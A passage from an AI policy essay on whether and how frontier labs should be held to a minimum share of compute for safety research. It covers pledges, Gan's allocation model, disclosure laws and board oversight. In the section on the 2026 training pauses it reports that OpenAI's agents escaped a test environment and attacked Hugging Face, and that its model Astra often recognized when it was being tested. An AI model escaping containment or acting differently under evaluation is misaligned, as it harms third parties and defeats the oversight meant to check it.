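Regulators can also do harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to avoid rules that put cautious labs at a disadvantage or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. A compute percentage is fairly hard to misuse because it applies equally to every frontier lab. A limit based on assessors' opinions about risk would give a hostile government more room to punish a company it disliked.

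Opponents of limits also worry about competition from China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on American labs' compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. That conclusion is about rules meant to slow capability research, and a small minimum share of compute for safety work would shrink the lead much less.

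### The case for outside limits

Executives who consider only the value of safety work to the lab will give it less compute than is best for society, even if they judge every experiment correctly, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people with no stake in the company.

Executives who want to do more for safety also have to worry about competitors. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers. She points out that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

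The labs could try to solve this by agreeing on a common minimum for safety compute, but competitors that jointly restrict output or slow innovation may break US antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing exemptions, including one for cooperative research, offer only partial protection. An agreement on safety research alone might carry less legal risk than one that caps capability research, though a high enough safety minimum also limits the compute left for other work. A minimum set by law would let labs act together without a private agreement.

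Without outside checks, a promise can lapse while the company still advertises it. In May 2026, OpenAI's safety page still described a Superalignment team and a commitment of "20% of our compute", according to *Superalignment Research Commitment* by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies. OpenAI had closed the team two years earlier, and the original promise covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023. Someone may have forgotten to update the page, but OpenAI would probably have noticed if it had to report on the pledge every quarter.

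In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares in advance. Gan's model starts with a lab that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. In the model, humanity has a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of AI if development goes ahead at full speed. A regulator can move more compute to safety, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how late new capabilities arrive. Gan finds that choosing constant shares before anyone knows how well safety research works is only slightly worse than choosing them afterwards, unless safety research also speeds up capabilities.

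In the main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety, with more of the shift early on, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent. If the risk starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, including how much danger each unit of safety research removes, so they aren't evidence that a real quota would work this well. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which is highly uncertain about it.

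Gan mainly asks who should give up the chips. Taking them from serving means customers lose service immediately, while taking them from capability research means customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that this research would eventually release. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. In the model, a research share that high favors taking the chips from capability research.

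The slowdown would be smaller than the cut in compute. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so if a lab cut capability research from 50 percent of its compute to 10 percent, that research would still proceed at about 45 percent of its former speed. The AI Futures Project's plan has roughly that effect, because it leaves 5 percent for capability research and the project assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent.

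Limits could also start only when the danger is clearer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, would first have experts specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed that threshold, the government would reward it for moving compute and staff from the risky work to serving customers or to safety work. Executives would decide the split until then, but someone outside the company would have to be able to tell when it crossed the threshold.

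### The training pauses of 2026

Executives have already paused or delayed valuable work for safety reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused reinforcement-learning training and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed other development. Rodriguez reports that it also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and do more safety tests. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

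These decisions are good evidence for leaving the split to executives, who could act without waiting for a legislature and made a real sacrifice. Anthropic's delay also counts against Rodriguez's claim that no company wants to slow down first, because no particular incident forced the delay. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of foresight, since they followed an attack by its own agents.

Stopping a run doesn't by itself give safety researchers any chips, since the lab can use the freed chips for customers or other experiments. Rodriguez explains what OpenAI did with the time but not how it used the chips. OpenAI may have used some for its new safety monitoring, but that is a guess. Anthropic planned to improve alignment and security during its delay, but that doesn't show how it used its chips either.

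Executives can also decide for themselves when to end a pause. Rodriguez says that OpenAI released Astra even though safety testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe, partly because it often recognized that it was being tested. An outside rule could have specified in advance what the tests had to establish before the lab resumed training or released the model.

### What a checkable pledge has to fix

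A lab making a pledge first has to define safety work and decide who settles doubtful cases. Defining the total is just as important. Epoch AI distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. Dean and Larsen also count idle chips, which make up 7 percent of the total in their invented example. A lab can shrink the total by moving work elsewhere. If it uses 100 units of compute, 10 of them for safety, and pays a contractor to use another 25 generating training data, safety gets 10 percent of the compute the lab uses itself but 8 percent of all the compute it pays for.

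The period should be short enough that a lab can't postpone the whole obligation. Early safety research can make all later work less dangerous, which is why Gan's model puts more of it near the start. A quarterly minimum would protect early safety experiments better than a four-year total.

Converting different chips to a common unit keeps a lab from meeting its pledge with old, slow ones. Since scattered chips can't train a large model, the lab may also have to pledge some of the compute in large blocks.

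The lab needs a separate rule for surges in demand. It could protect safety jobs completely, or borrow their chips and make up the lost computing time by a deadline. If it takes 1,000 chips for three weeks, it would owe the team 3,000 chip-weeks. Borrowing works for research that can wait, but not for a test that has to finish before next week's launch.

Finally, someone independent has to check the records, and the lab has to face a penalty for a breach. Dean and Larsen propose reports as often as every two weeks, eventually included in financial disclosures or required by regulation. They expect executives and directors to check the numbers more carefully if they could get into trouble for false ones. Liability for false reports isn't enough, though, because a lab could truthfully report that it had missed its minimum. A pledge could require the lab to make up the missing compute before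 starting another large training run.

Outsiders have asked labs to commit a share of their money, as well as their compute, to safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. It described this as comparable to funding for capabilities, which is true only if much of the remaining two-thirds goes to something other than capabilities.

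A budget can pay for people as well as compute, which suits their view that more compute alone can't solve these problems. But it doesn't guarantee safety researchers any compute. A company that spends $6 billion on research compute and $3 billion on research staff could in principle meet the target by employing only safety researchers and giving them no compute.

The table compares that proposal with OpenAI's pledge and with the safety shares Anthropic disclosed for one week in July 2026. Anthropic was reporting measured shares rather than setting a target.

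| Term | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | One-third proposal | Anthropic's disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety work | Aligning superintelligence; in 2024, safety efforts across the company | A list of research problems, plus safety and ethical use | Includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability; ties count as capability |
| Total | Compute secured by July 2023, amount unpublished | AI research and development budget | Compute used for AI research |
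| Period | Four years, no schedule | None given | July 13 to 20, 2026; regular updates planned |
| Chip quality | Not specified | Not applicable to a budget | No promise about future chips |
| Surges | No rule | No rule | No promise |
| Auditor | None named | None named for the budget | Outside evaluators planned |
| Breach | No penalty | No penalty | No target |

Anthropic's disclosure comes closest to something outsiders could check, although it commits the company to the least. The company acknowledged that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort and that labs have no standard method for producing such figures, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic could turn the measurement into a commitment by setting a minimum for future quarters and letting its evaluators publish the result.

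### Legal duties to disclose

Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. None of these four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, requires a company to disclose how it divides compute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method.

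State laws on frontier AI include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. A company can describe how it tests its models without disclosing how many chips its safety researchers get. Dean and Larsen recommend adding a compute disclosure to the safety framework a company publishes under SB 53, which suggests the law doesn't already require one.

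Such a duty is harder to rule out under the RAISE Act or the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. ConductAtlas says that most places have no specific mandatory rules on long-term alignment research, although this research overlaps with the risk assessments that EU law requires for the most capable models. Anthropic presented its July figures as a new kind of measurement, so labs probably weren't already publishing comparable shares under any law. A regulator might still be able to ask for them in confidence.

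A federal minimum looks unlikely soon. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, but Trump opposes binding AI rules. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. He thinks protection for whistleblowers at AI companies may have enough support to get past Trump. That would help outsiders check a compute pledge, because the people who told Fortune about the Superalignment team's refused compute requests feared losing their jobs or equity. The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblowers might be enough to verify compute shares if the penalties for cheating were severe.

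### Boards, the trust and outside evaluators

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote, which mostly protects the company's leaders from other shareholders. Investors who wanted chips moved from safety research to customers couldn't outvote the founders on ordinary matters, and neither could investors who thought safety got too little compute.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that generally elects most of Anthropic's directors, has a more direct way to influence the split. The directors it elects could ask for regular figures on safety compute, set a minimum, or replace a chief executive who ignored it. But thezvi reads the S-1 as saying that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Some employees hold special voting shares, allotted almost entirely by how much stock they have pledged to charity. He expects the trust to run Anthropic only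 after enough founders leave, and thinks it looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

OpenAI's board could also demand figures or set a minimum. Its strongest power is to fire the chief executive, but after it tried and failed to remove him in 2023, the Superalignment team reportedly found compute even harder to get. A narrower power might protect safety researchers better, such as requiring a board committee's consent before executives cut the researchers' compute. The committee each company promised in the White House accord could do this, but the signatories assigned it to oversee controls on models rather than long-term research.

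Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The company says they will monitor the compute figures, verify safety practices and report incidents. With that access, they could compare the published safety share with the records of individual compute jobs. They could also find out whether executives refuse compute requests from safety researchers more often than those from other teams, which nobody outside OpenAI could establish in the Superalignment case.

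Anthropic hasn't said the evaluators have a vote on who gets chips, so their influence will depend largely on what they can make public. A lab might not consider a gradual fall in safety's share of compute an incident. In that case, unless their agreements let them publish it anyway, the evaluators could watch the share fall for a year without being free to tell anyone outside the lab.
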